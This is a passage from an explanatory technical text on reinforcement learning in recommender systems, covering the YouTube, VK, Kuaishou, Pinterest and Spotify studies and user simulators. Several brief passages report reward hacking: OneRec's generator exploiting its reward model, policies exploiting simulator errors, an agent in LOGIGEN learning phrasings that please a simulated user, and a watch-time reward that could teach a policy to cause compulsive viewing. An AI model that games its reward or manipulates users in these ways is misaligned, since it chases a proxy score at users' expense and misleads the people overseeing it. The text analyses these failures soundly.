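Recommenders usually give each item a score and turn the scores into probabilities. When the app shows B and gets 12 minutes, REINFORCE raises B's score by 12 × (1 − 0.2), or 9.6 units, and lowers A's by the same amount. When the app shows A and gets 3 minutes, REINFORCE raises A's score by 3 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.6 units, and lowers B's by the same amount. B appears only 20% of the time, but its score rises by an average of 0.2 × 9.6 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 1.44 units.

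Every positive return raises the score of the item that earned it, even if the item is poor, so the outcome depends on how often each item appears. If the app learns from an old log in which A appeared 98% of the time, B's score changes by 0.02 × 9.6 − 0.98 × 0.6, or about −0.4, and the app learns to show B less often even though it is the better podcast. Importance weights of 10 for B and 0.82 for A restore the correct change of 1.44.

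### YouTube's 2019 system

Chen, Beutel and colleagues had to learn from old logs because their model couldn't update itself after each recommendation. Data arrived in batches every few hours, and much of it came from other recommenders. Their system has four main parts:

1. A recurrent neural network reads the user's history one event at a time. It calculates the new state from the old state and the latest video, using $s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_{a_t})$. Here $u_{a_t}$ is a list of numbers that represents the video, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The entries of $z_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new video to add.
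2. A softmax turns the state into a probability for each of millions of videos, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{s \cdot v_a/T} / \sum_{a'} e^{s \cdot v_{a'}/T}$. The list $v_a$ represents video $a$, and a higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random. Adding up millions of terms takes too long, so training uses a sample of videos, and the live system uses a fast search for the videos that best match the state.
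3. A second softmax estimates the logging policy, the probability $\hat\pi_0(a \mid s)$ that the existing recommenders would show each video. It uses the same state but can't alter it during training. It learns from every recommendation in the log, including those that nobody clicked.
4. The system multiplies each REINFORCE update by the importance weight $\pi/\hat\pi_0$, capped at $e^3$, or about 20.

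YouTube had to estimate the logging policy because the team didn't control many of the other recommenders, and some of them always made the same choice in a given situation. Learning a single model of the mixture of recommenders partly solves the problem of these fixed choices. If one recommender always shows Maya a drama and another always shows her a quiz, the model gives each some chance of appearing.

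The single weight is also a deliberate approximation. An exact correction would multiply it by the weights of all later recommendations that contributed to the return and adjust for how often the new policy reaches each state. In the five-step podcast session from the previous section, using one weight lowers the maximum weight from 1,024 to 4. This greatly reduces the noise but leaves a bias, because the return still depends on what the old recommenders showed next.

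### Recommending several videos at once

Ordinary REINFORCE learns to pick one best video, but YouTube fills a page. Suppose the system draws $K$ videos independently from $\pi$ and removes duplicates. A video is missing from the page only if all $K$ draws miss it, so its chance of appearing is

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\pi)^K.$$

To train the whole page, Chen, Beutel and colleagues replace $\pi$ with $\alpha$ in the weighted update. The chain rule then gives

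$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi_0}\,G\,\nabla \log \alpha = \frac{1}{\pi_0}\,G\,\frac{d\alpha}{d\pi}\,\nabla \pi = \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\cdot K(1-\pi)^{K-1}\cdot G\,\nabla \log \pi.$$

This is the earlier update times a new factor, $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. With $K = 16$, the value YouTube used, the factor behaves like this:

| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
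| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

Training sharply raises the probability of a good video that rarely appears. Once the video is almost certain to be on the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves probability for other good videos.

The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that a video's return doesn't depend on what appears beside it.

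### What the corrections change in simulations

The YouTube team tested both corrections in small simulations with ten items and no user state. To test the importance weights, they gave each item a reward equal to its number, from 1 to 10. The logging policy showed low-reward items more often, with item 1 shown ten times as often as item 10.

Without weights, training makes each item's probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the log. The best and worst items each get 4.5%, while the two in the middle get 13.6% each. The average reward rises from 4 under the logging policy to 5.5, the same as choosing uniformly at random. With weights, the policy learns to pick item 10 every time.

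The task for testing the top-K correction was to recommend two of ten items. One item had a reward of 10, another had 9, and the other eight had 1 each. The logging policy showed all ten equally often. With importance weights alone, nearly all the probability went to the best item, so the policy no longer distinguished the second-best item from the eight poor ones. With the top-K multiplier, the two best items split the probability roughly 60% to 40%, according to Rawat's reading of the paper's chart. Two draws from that policy, counting a repeated item only once, give an average total reward of about 14.2, compared with 10 for a policy that always draws the best item.

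### The live tests at YouTube

The model was one of many that proposed videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video, and a separate ranker made the final choice. A recommendation that the user didn't click received a reward of zero. Other rewards depended on what the user did, and the system added them up over 4 to 10 hours.

The team introduced its changes one after another, and each became part of the baseline for later tests.

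| Change | Baseline | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing some picks at random | The same model, always showing its top picks | No significant change | Not reported |
| Also training on data from random picks | The same amount of data without random picks | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Importance weights | Training weighted only by reward | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier | Importance weights alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |

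We can't add these figures together to get the total benefit of reinforcement learning, because they come from different comparisons.

The system kept some of its top picks and drew the rest at random from a larger set of likely candidates, in proportion to their probabilities, because showing people arbitrary videos would have led to inappropriate recommendations. This didn't measurably reduce viewing time. To test whether the resulting data were useful, the team trained one model on data from 95% of users, none of whom got random picks, and another on data from equally many users, including 5% who did. The second model did 0.07% better, which is a small gain, but it came from a small amount of exploration. The random picks provide little information about videos that the model already rates as very unlikely to succeed.

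Importance weights nearly tripled the share of proposed videos from outside the old model's favourites. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen, Beutel and colleagues take as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. But viewing time didn't detectably change, so people may simply have spent less time on each video.

The top-K correction had the clearest benefit, and a later test that varied $K$ supports this. Compared with the production value of 16, setting $K$ to 1, which removes the correction, lowered viewing time by 0.66%. Setting it to 2 lowered viewing time by 0.35%, and 32 did about as well as 16. In a follow-up test, setting $K$ to 8 raised viewing time by 0.15%, so 16 wasn't quite the best value.

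Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 lowered viewing time by 0.52%, probably because it gave too much influence to a few logged videos that happened to get good results.

### Whether planning ahead caused the gains

Rawat points out that the YouTube tests don't show that accounting for later rewards helped. The team never varied the discount factor, and in its simulations a recommendation had no effect on later ones. Each live test also compared the model with its immediate predecessor, not with a contextual bandit.

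All the successful changes would also make sense for a contextual bandit. Bandits learn from biased logs too, and for them the single importance weight corrects that bias exactly. They can use the top-K method to fill a page, and they benefit from exploration. The improvements could therefore have come entirely from better use of the logs rather than from planning.

A fairer test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the 4-to-10-hour return and one on the immediate reward. Even if the first did better, that would be evidence about planning over several hours, not about whether the system can learn which podcast Maya will still enjoy in two months.

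### Accounting for later recommendations

A single weight leaves the return dependent on the old recommenders' later choices. One way to reduce this problem is to train a critic, a second model that estimates $Q(s,a)$ for the new policy. The policy, or actor, then learns from the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx E\left[w_t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

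YouTube developed an actor-critic version of its recommender in 2022. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) describes YouTube's work as still using capped one-step weights. A critic can estimate what would happen if the new policy also made the later recommendations, but errors in its estimates directly affect the policy's training.

Matveev and colleagues at the Russian company VK instead keep more of the weights. Suppose Maya got a good return after song A, but only because the old recommender followed it with three songs that the new policy would never choose. A single weight would still give A full credit. The VK team multiplies the weights of up to $n$ recommendations, starting with the current one:

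$$w_{t:t+n-1} = \prod_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\hat\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

They tested this on Yambda-5B, a public music data set with five billion interactions. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Tracks that people looked up themselves count as part of the user's history but not as the recommender's actions. The reward for a track is

$$r = \text{like} + 0.1 \times \text{share of the track listened to},$$

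so a like counts as much as listening to ten whole tracks. People liked only 1.13% of the tracks. The discount factor was 0.9, which makes a reward ten tracks later count about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The team multiplied up to ten weights and capped the product at 0.5. Every recommendation whose product is above 0.5 therefore gets the same weight, so the correction can play down choices the new policy would avoid but can't emphasise those it strongly favours.

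For comparison, the researchers trained one model to predict the next recommended track and another to predict only tracks that people liked or played in full. All three models had the same architecture, starting point and training budget. The table shows the estimated return per session for each model.

| Model | Importance sampling | Simulated user responses | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
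| Next successful track | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

REINFORCE came first by every estimate, but its lead over the model trained on successful tracks ranged from 0.2% to 10%. The importance sampling estimate for REINFORCE was two and a half times the actual return in the test log, 0.586, which is hard to believe. The simulated estimates put all three models below the old recommender. Matveev and colleagues consider the doubly robust estimates the most plausible, and these give REINFORCE a 2% lead.

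Using ten weights instead of one raised the doubly robust estimate from 0.625 to 0.631, and using fifteen lowered it slightly. With no weights, the estimate was 0.613, lower than for a model trained on successful tracks. Correcting for the old policy therefore seems to matter more than choosing REINFORCE. As at YouTube, the reported comparisons don't include the same REINFORCE model with a discount factor of zero.

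The VK team also tried planning at the moment of recommendation. The policy generates several possible continuations of eight tracks, a model of user feedback predicts how the listener would respond, and the app plays the first track of the best continuation. More continuations led to higher predicted returns for all three models, and the one trained on successful tracks slightly overtook REINFORCE. Because the same feedback model chose the tracks and scored the result, part of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to compare their offline results with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

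### Training without importance weights

Liang and Vlassis, who worked at Netflix and Adobe, propose avoiding importance weights. They start from the uncorrected training that did badly in YouTube's ten-item simulation. When rewards aren't negative, this training maximises a lower bound on the new policy's value, apart from a constant, so it can improve on the old policy even though it doesn't find the best one. In the simulation, it raised the average reward from 4 to 5.5. Training again on a log collected by the new policy would raise the average to about 6.6, and further rounds would bring it closer to 10.

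Their own method adds a penalty for moving away from the logging policy. For a contextual bandit, the ideal result is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\; e^{r(s,a)/\tau}.$$

A large $\tau$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. The app from the previous section showed podcast B 20% of the time and had click rates of 10% for A and 30% for B. The new policy shows B 23% of the time with $\tau = 1$ and 65% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$.

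Liang and Vlassis argue that small steps suit recommenders because the existing policy is usually decent and services retrain often. In their offline tests, importance weighting tended to move the policy too far from the log, and the distance was hard to control. Their approach gives up some speed for safety, and it poorly suits a service whose current policy almost never shows the best items.

### How Kuaishou trains OneRec

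Kuaishou's generative recommender can propose videos that nobody has been shown and learn from a reward model's scores for them. The company's first paper on the system, *OneRec* (2025), describes a model that generates a list of videos for a whole session. The team used a reward model to help pick out poor examples from the generator's output, then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs.

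The later *OneRec Technical Report* describes a different procedure. The generator first learns to predict videos that the old system showed people. Since this mostly teaches it to imitate the old system, a reinforcement learning stage follows:

1. For a random 1% of users, the generator proposes 512 videos.
2. A reward model gives each video a score, which Kuaishou calls the P-Score. This model learns from records of clicks, likes, watch time and other behaviour, and combines them differently for different users.
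3. The system compares each score $r_i$ with the others for the same user, using $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. Training makes videos with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can go.

If four videos score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, their values of $A$ are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The generator learns to favour the last one, although the user may never see it.

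In live tests, adding this stage with the P-Score raised time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on its Lite version. Kuaishou treats 0.1% as statistically significant.

OneRec represents each video as a short string of codes. Training it to make poor videos less likely unexpectedly made other valid strings less likely too, and more than half of the strings it generated no longer matched any real video. Adding a reward for valid strings raised the valid share to 95%.

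### Whether OneRec optimises long-run reward

Matveev and colleagues argue that systems such as OneRec learn to match a ranking model instead of optimising long-run reward. This is a fair description of the system in the *OneRec Technical Report*. Its reward is another model's score for one video, and its training objective has no term for later rewards, which makes it a contextual bandit in MDP terms.

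Kuaishou's own tests support the same conclusion. With the predicted chance of a view as the reward, reinforcement learning raised time in the app by 0.49% when the system generated 32 candidates per request, 0.38% with 128, and only 0.09% with 512, the number used in production. We would expect this if training mainly teaches the generator to find videos that the reward model scores highly, because generating more candidates also makes those videos easier to find.

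A higher score from the reward model doesn't guarantee better results for users. Training on candidates from the current generator, instead of an older copy, raised the predicted chance of a view by 5.6% but increased time in the app by only 0.04%. The Kuaishou team attributes the gap to slight reward hacking, in which the generator exploits flaws in the reward. The team calls its reward design "very rudimentary".

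But the first half of the VK team's criticism doesn't apply to Kuaishou's next version, which replaces the reward model's score with feedback from people who saw the videos (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). The system compares how long Maya watched a video with how long she watched others of similar length in her history. A video in the top quarter of a training batch by this measure gets +1, a video she disliked gets −1, and the rest aren't used in training. Unlike the watch-time correction that Kuaishou tested in 2022, this method never converts the comparison back into seconds, so it is less likely to favour long videos.

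Kuaishou tested both kinds of reward with the new model. The table shows results in the main app, relative to the first OneRec system.

| Measure | Reward model | Feedback from viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

The reward based mostly on watch time did about as well on time in the app but much worse on comments and forwards. Kuaishou still used it in the deployed version to keep the system simple.

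Training on real feedback again raises the problem of learning from old logs. Kuaishou knows the probability of each recommendation that OneRec made, but not of those from its older, multi-stage system. For the older system's recommendations, it sets the ratio of new to old probabilities to 1, which amounts to training without importance weights. In a test that used only data from the older system, comments in the main app fell by 5.0% and videos viewed by 0.9%. When the data included OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%. Similarly, according to Rawat, A/B results for a Facebook notification system were neutral at first and improved as the system learned from more of its own decisions.

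In this kind of training, negative feedback on unlikely items can cause very large updates. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is proportional to $1/\pi$, so if a user dislikes a video to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the update has a factor of 1,000, even though there is almost no probability left to remove. Kuaishou's method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, replaces this factor with roughly $1/(1-\pi)$, which is about 1 in this example.

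The second half of the criticism still holds for OneRec-V2. Its reward covers one video at a time, and the Kuaishou team says it connects short-term and long-term returns with rules instead of letting the model "directly optimize its long-term value". A measure of how often people used the app over seven days rose by 0.07% in the main app and 0.03% in the Lite version. But those figures come from comparing the whole new system, including its new architecture, with the old one, and retention can improve without being part of the reward.

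When OneRec-V2 handled every request for a group of users in the tests, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in the Lite version. The reward doesn't measure this drop. The system has little feedback to learn from on new videos, so showing fewer of them could make later recommendations worse. It could also discourage the people who make them.

More recent work from Kuaishou and the University of Science and Technology of China fits the VK team's description. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study the gradient-bounding method on public data sets and find that it trains more stably than the alternatives they tested. Their task is to recommend the next item, and a fixed model scores that item to provide the reward.

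## Learning the long-run value of items shown in lists

REINFORCE adjusts the policy once the full return that follows a recommendation is known. A recommender can instead learn the value function $Q$ and show whatever has the highest value. It can update $Q$ before the full return is known by using its own prediction for the part that hasn't happened yet.

### Adding today's reward to a prediction

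Suppose a podcast app estimates that recommending a history show to Maya is worth 10 minutes of listening in the long run. She listens for 6 minutes. The next day the app recommends a comedy show, which it estimates is worth 12 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.9, this experience suggests that recommending the history show was worth 6 + 0.9 × 12, or 16.8 minutes. One day is weak evidence, so the app moves its estimate only a tenth of the way toward 16.8, from 10 to 10.68.

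This method is SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action. With a learning rate $\alpha$ (0.1 in the example), the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right].$$

SARSA uses the show that the app really recommended next, so it learns the value of the policy that produced the data. Q-learning uses the best show that the app could have recommended next:

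$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

If the app's estimate for a science show is 15 minutes, Q-learning raises the history show's estimate to 10.95 instead. Q-learning can therefore learn about the best policy from a log that a worse one produced. However, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and each update passes part of that error back to the estimates for earlier recommendations.

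SARSA can also lead to a better policy. Switching to recommending the shows with the highest SARSA values is one step of policy iteration. The app can then collect new data and repeat the process.

### From pages to items

The action in these formulas is whatever the app shows, often a whole page. Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that Spotify could build a 30-track playlist from 1,000 candidates in about $10^{89}$ ways. No service could try more than a tiny fraction of these playlists, or search them all in the split second before a page loads.

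Ie and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called SlateQ, which makes two assumptions:

- The user takes at most one item from the page.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the item she takes, not on what else was on the page.

The value of a page $A$ is then the sum of each item's probability of being the user's choice times its own long-run value:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i).$$

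Here $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the long-run value of item $i$ once the user has chosen it. Choosing nothing counts as one more item on every page. The app now only has to learn values for individual items.

It also needs a choice model to predict which item the user will pick. In the model that Ie and colleagues mainly use, each item has an appeal $v$, and the probability that the user picks it is $v$ divided by the total appeal of all the options on the page, including picking nothing. Services can use their existing click predictions as measures of appeal.

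Suppose a page offers a prank clip with an appeal of 3 and a value of 5, and a documentary with an appeal of 1 and a value of 20. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. Maya takes the clip 60% of the time, the documentary 20% and nothing 20%, so the page is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 7. If a lecture with an appeal of 1 and a value of 5 replaces the clip, each option has a one-third chance and the page is worth 8.33. The lecture has the same value as the clip, but it draws Maya away from the documentary less often.

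In this model, adding an item raises a page's value only if the item is worth more than the page was without it. A page with only the documentary is worth 10, so adding either the clip or the lecture lowers its value. The clip lowers it more because the clip is more tempting.

The simplest way to fill a page is to rank items by appeal times value, which Ie and colleagues call top-k. The clip scores 15 and the lecture 5, so top-k produces the worse page. A greedy method that recalculates the page's value before each addition would choose the lecture, though it doesn't always find the best page. Ie and colleagues also show how to find the best page exactly by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently.

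To learn an item's value, SlateQ adds the reward to the discounted value of the next page. For example, if the reward is minutes watched, the discount factor is 0.9, and Maya watches a video for 4 minutes before reaching a page worth 7, SlateQ moves its estimate of that video's value toward 4 + 0.9 × 7, or 10.3.

### SlateQ in simulation

Ie and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, who chose from three items at a time, drawn from 20 topics. Six topics had high average quality and the other 14 had low average quality. Users chose by topic and couldn't see an item's quality beforehand. Each user had 200 units of time and spent 4 on each item they watched, but got some of it back if the item was good. What they watched also changed their interests. A recommender could therefore lengthen sessions by showing better items and by shifting users' interests towards better topics.

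| Method | Engagement per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Immediate engagement only, greedy pages | 166.3 | −0.55 |
| SARSA, top-k pages | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SARSA, greedy pages | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| Q-learning, exact optimization | 174.6 | −0.31 |

Accounting for later rewards and filling the page well both helped. SARSA with top-k pages beat the short-term recommender by 2.1 units, and switching from top-k to greedy pages added another 3.7.

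In another test, ordinary Q-learning treated each of 1,140 possible pages as a separate action. It reached 164.2 units, compared with 170.7 for SlateQ with SARSA, and took about six times as long to train. When users scanned the page from top to bottom, contrary to SlateQ's choice model, SlateQ with SARSA still scored 166.8, while the short-term recommender scored 163.6. Q-learning with top-k pages fell slightly behind SARSA, which Ie and colleagues attribute to Q-learning using the wrong choice model to find the best next page.

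These results show that SlateQ can find long-run benefits where they exist, but the researchers built those benefits into the simulation, so the results don't measure how large such benefits are on a real service. The researchers also let the recommender see every user's interests and every item's quality.

### Three weeks on YouTube

The live test changed one of the predictions that YouTube's home page ranker combined to score videos. The control version used predicted immediate engagement, and the new version used predicted long-run engagement. Both versions used the same network design, inputs and other predictions, and both filled the page with the k highest-scoring videos.

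The new version learned from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. Since visits can be minutes or days apart, it discounted later engagement by elapsed time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, for example, engagement three days later would count for 73% of its value, however many visits came in between.

A small fraction of users got the new version for three weeks, and their engagement was consistently and significantly higher than the control group's. Ie and colleagues published charts of the relative gains but not absolute engagement. They also didn't report the discount factor or the number of days over which they counted rewards, so we can't tell how far into the future the system was optimizing engagement.

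The test is still better evidence for planning than YouTube's REINFORCE tests, which never compared a long horizon with a short one. But the test used SARSA, so it measured a single improvement step from the existing policy, not the best policy that Q-learning might find. It also measured engagement, which the system was learning to increase, and it ran for three weeks, which is too short to show whether people were glad of the extra viewing.

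### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption suits YouTube's home page, where people watch one video at a time and a return to the page counts as a new choice. But a playlist succeeds only if people listen to many of its tracks, which is why Tomasi and colleagues rejected SlateQ. Ie and colleagues suggest a correction for multiple choices, but it assumes that users choose each item independently.

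The second assumption fails when people respond to things they don't open. Maya may read six alarming headlines, open none of them and close the news app in a worse mood. SlateQ would treat that visit like any other in which she chose nothing. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that unopened items can affect users, for instance by making them curious, but expect watched items to have a larger effect.

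The choice model can also be wrong. Suppose the app adds a second, nearly identical prank clip to the page with the documentary. The model predicts that Maya's chance of choosing the documentary will fall from 20% to 12.5%. In reality, the second clip would mostly take views from the first, and her chance of choosing the documentary would fall only slightly.

### Position and the value of leaving

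SlateQ's main choice model also ignores the order of items on the page. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later YouTube system that accounts for this order. In its model, a user looks at the items from top to bottom and, at each one, clicks, moves on to the next or abandons the page.

The system also gives abandonment a value. Someone who leaves the panel beside a video may find something else through the home page or search, so YouTube shouldn't count her departure as worth nothing. The system therefore estimates an item's lift, the expected future reward if she clicks it minus the expected future reward if she abandons the page. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best order ranks items by

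$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{abandon}}} \times \text{lift}.$$

Suppose one video has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of abandonment and a lift of 5. Its score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) × 5, or 4. A second video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of abandonment and a lift of 10. Its score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) × 10, or 5, so it goes first. This order has an expected lift of 1.80, compared with 1.75 for the reverse.

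Unlike SlateQ, the system learns from the rewards that users later produced, without using its own predictions to estimate the rest of the return. It trains on about 1% of traffic and occasionally moves a random candidate to the top to gather evidence about it.

YouTube tested the system in stages, using a measure of long-term user satisfaction:

| Change | Effect on the main measure | 95% interval |
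|---|---|---|
| A simplified version replaces a hand-designed formula | +0.21% | 0.04% to 0.38% |
| Add the top-to-bottom click model | +0.66% | 0.60% to 0.72% |
| Set the value of abandonment to zero | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |

When the researchers set the value of abandonment to zero, satisfaction from the panel's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction fell because the panel kept people who would have been more satisfied elsewhere on YouTube. A team that measured only the panel would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

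The first comparison changed the whole ranking method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of looking further ahead. The system also keeps SlateQ's assumption that the future depends only on the item the user clicks.

### Training on simulated users

Q-learning has to try many actions to learn their values, and trying them on real people means some users get bad recommendations. In a simulator, a policy can try actions on artificial users instead. Google's RecSim, which grew out of the SlateQ experiments, has separate models for users, items and choices, and researchers can change each one. However, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the user models in RecSim and similar toolkits as overly simplistic.

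Companies can learn a simulator from their logs instead. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, turned an existing recommendation model at Pinterest into one. The model already predicted whether a user would save a video, watch it for at least 10 seconds, hide it or leave. Training works like this:

1. The simulator starts from a real user's recent history.
2. The policy picks a video, and the model predicts the user's response.
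3. The policy receives the predicted probability of a save as its reward.
4. The simulator adds the video and the predicted response to the history, and the process repeats until the simulated user leaves.
5. Q-learning updates the values, starting from a copy of the existing model so that the policy is reasonable from the outset.

The policy picks the highest-valued video 80% of the time. Otherwise, it explores by drawing from the top quarter of candidates, favouring those with higher values. In a small experiment, this worked better than exploring among all candidates.

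The researchers compared the result with a policy that always chose the video with the highest immediate chance of a save, first in the simulator and then in an A/B test on 40 million users.

| Measure | Simulated change | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Watches of at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Saves | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Hides | −2.5% | Not reported |

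The simulator correctly predicted which measures would rise, but it underestimated the gain in videos watched by a factor of three. Both policies aimed at saves, so the test provides some evidence that planning helped. But a ranker based only on saves is a weak baseline for increasing viewing, since most rankers combine several predictions. The discount factor was 0.75, so a save ten videos later counted for less than 6% of an immediate one, and the policy planned only within a session.

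### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Suppose a service's users have never seen more than three clips by the same comedian in a row. The service's simulator learns that people finish 60% of her clips and 50% of a varied mix, but it has no data on whether longer runs bore them. A policy trained in the simulator shows 20 of her clips in a row, because the simulator predicts that viewers will finish 12 of them, compared with 10 from the mix. If real viewers finish only 20% of her clips after the third, they will finish about five of the 20.

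The policy finds this mistake because exploiting it raises the policy's score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) explains that a powerful learner will find even tiny inaccuracies in a simulator and use them to get an artificially high score. As with predicted survey scores, accuracy on old logs does little to prevent this. Errors also accumulate because each simulated response becomes part of the history the simulator uses to predict the next one.

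A technical choice in RecoMind's simulator can create such an error. The simulator treats a response as having happened if its predicted probability exceeds a cutoff (the paper's example is 0.5). With that cutoff, a simulated user with a steady 10% chance of leaving after each video would never leave, whereas a real one would watch ten videos on average. Ben Ayed and colleagues argue that using the existing model's predictions as rewards keeps the new policy close to current behaviour. That may prevent wild recommendations, but the policy can still favour videos that the existing model overrates.

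One way to find and correct these errors is the policy-aware method, which trains a simulator against an opponent that searches for policies whose simulated value differs most from their real value. In the comedian example, the opponent would look for a policy like the run of 20 clips, and training would then correct the simulator's prediction. But the service still needs evidence of how real people respond to such a run.

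### Checks against real users

The most detailed comparison with real users comes from YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick artists they like. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*. They inferred earlier users' tastes from what those users listened to in the weeks after signing up, then trained a network to predict which artists a user with given tastes would pick and when they would stop picking. The simulated users interacted with YouTube Music's actual software.

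The researchers used the simulator to predict the effect of a new way of choosing which artists to show. YouTube Music later launched the new method, so they could compare the prediction with what happened.

| Source | Users | Change in artists selected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% | −5.05% to 3.04% |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −0.11% to 2.83% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.03% to 2.36% |

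The simulation came closer to the launch result than the live experiment did, but all three intervals overlap. The simulation's narrower interval accounts for chance differences among simulated users but not for the possibility that the simulator is wrong. Simulating more users would narrow the interval without making the simulator more accurate.

In a second test, the simulator ranked three settings of another policy in the same order as a large live experiment. A random ranking would match that order one time in six, and the top two settings differed by only 0.04 percentage points in the live data. Hsu and colleagues say such forecasts are useful if the training data are varied and the new policy isn't radically different from earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can easily violate the second condition, because it searches for policies that behave differently.

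Spotify's playlist simulator had the advantage of learning from sessions in which the company had shuffled the tracks at random. Tomasi and colleagues used it to train a Q-learning agent that builds a playlist one track at a time. They compared four policies in a week-long test with 2 million users, and the simulated scores agreed with the live ones, though one of the four was random ordering, which any useful simulator should rank last. Listeners finished 10% more tracks per session with the agent than with Spotify's existing system, but the interval ran from −27% to +47%, so the test didn't establish whether the agent was better.

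It also couldn't show a benefit from planning, because the simulator used for training assumed that a listener's response to a track didn't depend on earlier tracks. Under that assumption, the best policy is to play the tracks with the highest predicted completion rates, and the agent performed about the same as a policy that did this.

### Users played by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to simulate users. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) describes an early version, Agent4Rec. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated users who look at images on the page, remember earlier recommendations and get tired. A language model may have learned from its training data that people tire of one comedian, even if a service's logs contain no example. It can also explain a response in words, and *More Than a Score* (2026) uses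 these explanations to improve a recommender's suggestions.

But simulated users can give plausible explanations for behaviour that doesn't match that of real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people using AI assistants to complete tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Neither study covers media recommendation, where a simulated user who is too easily pleased would make a poor policy look good.

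Policies can exploit these simulators too. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an AI agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but became worse at its actual task. It apparently learned which phrasings got a favourable response from that simulator. Varying the simulated user's behaviour reduced the problem.

Tests on recommendation itself remain limited. *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping assistant on simulated conversations and reports better recommendations, but the assistant's performance varies with the simulator. The paper leaves tests with real users to future work. The short-video simulator in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) is designed to reproduce qualitative patterns, a much lower standard than predicting the 0.2% or 0.7% changes that YouTube measures.

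*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) builds a simulator by training a language model on real viewing sessions to predict watch time, first for the average user and then for individuals. Such a simulator could help a service recognise compulsive viewing. But if a recommendation policy is rewarded for watch time, a more accurate simulator would also make it easier for the policy to learn how to cause compulsive viewing.

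## Effects that build up over weeks and months

A simulator can run through two months of visits in seconds, but it can't reveal a long-run effect that is missing from its data. Maystre and colleagues describe three difficulties Spotify had to overcome to find such effects among real listeners. First, one recommendation changes a listener's next two months far less than chance does. Second, many recommendations contribute to any habit a listener forms. Third, separate teams control the home page, search and playlists, and each usually tunes its own part for immediate results.

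### One recommendation among thousands

A common rule for the size of an A/B test is

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

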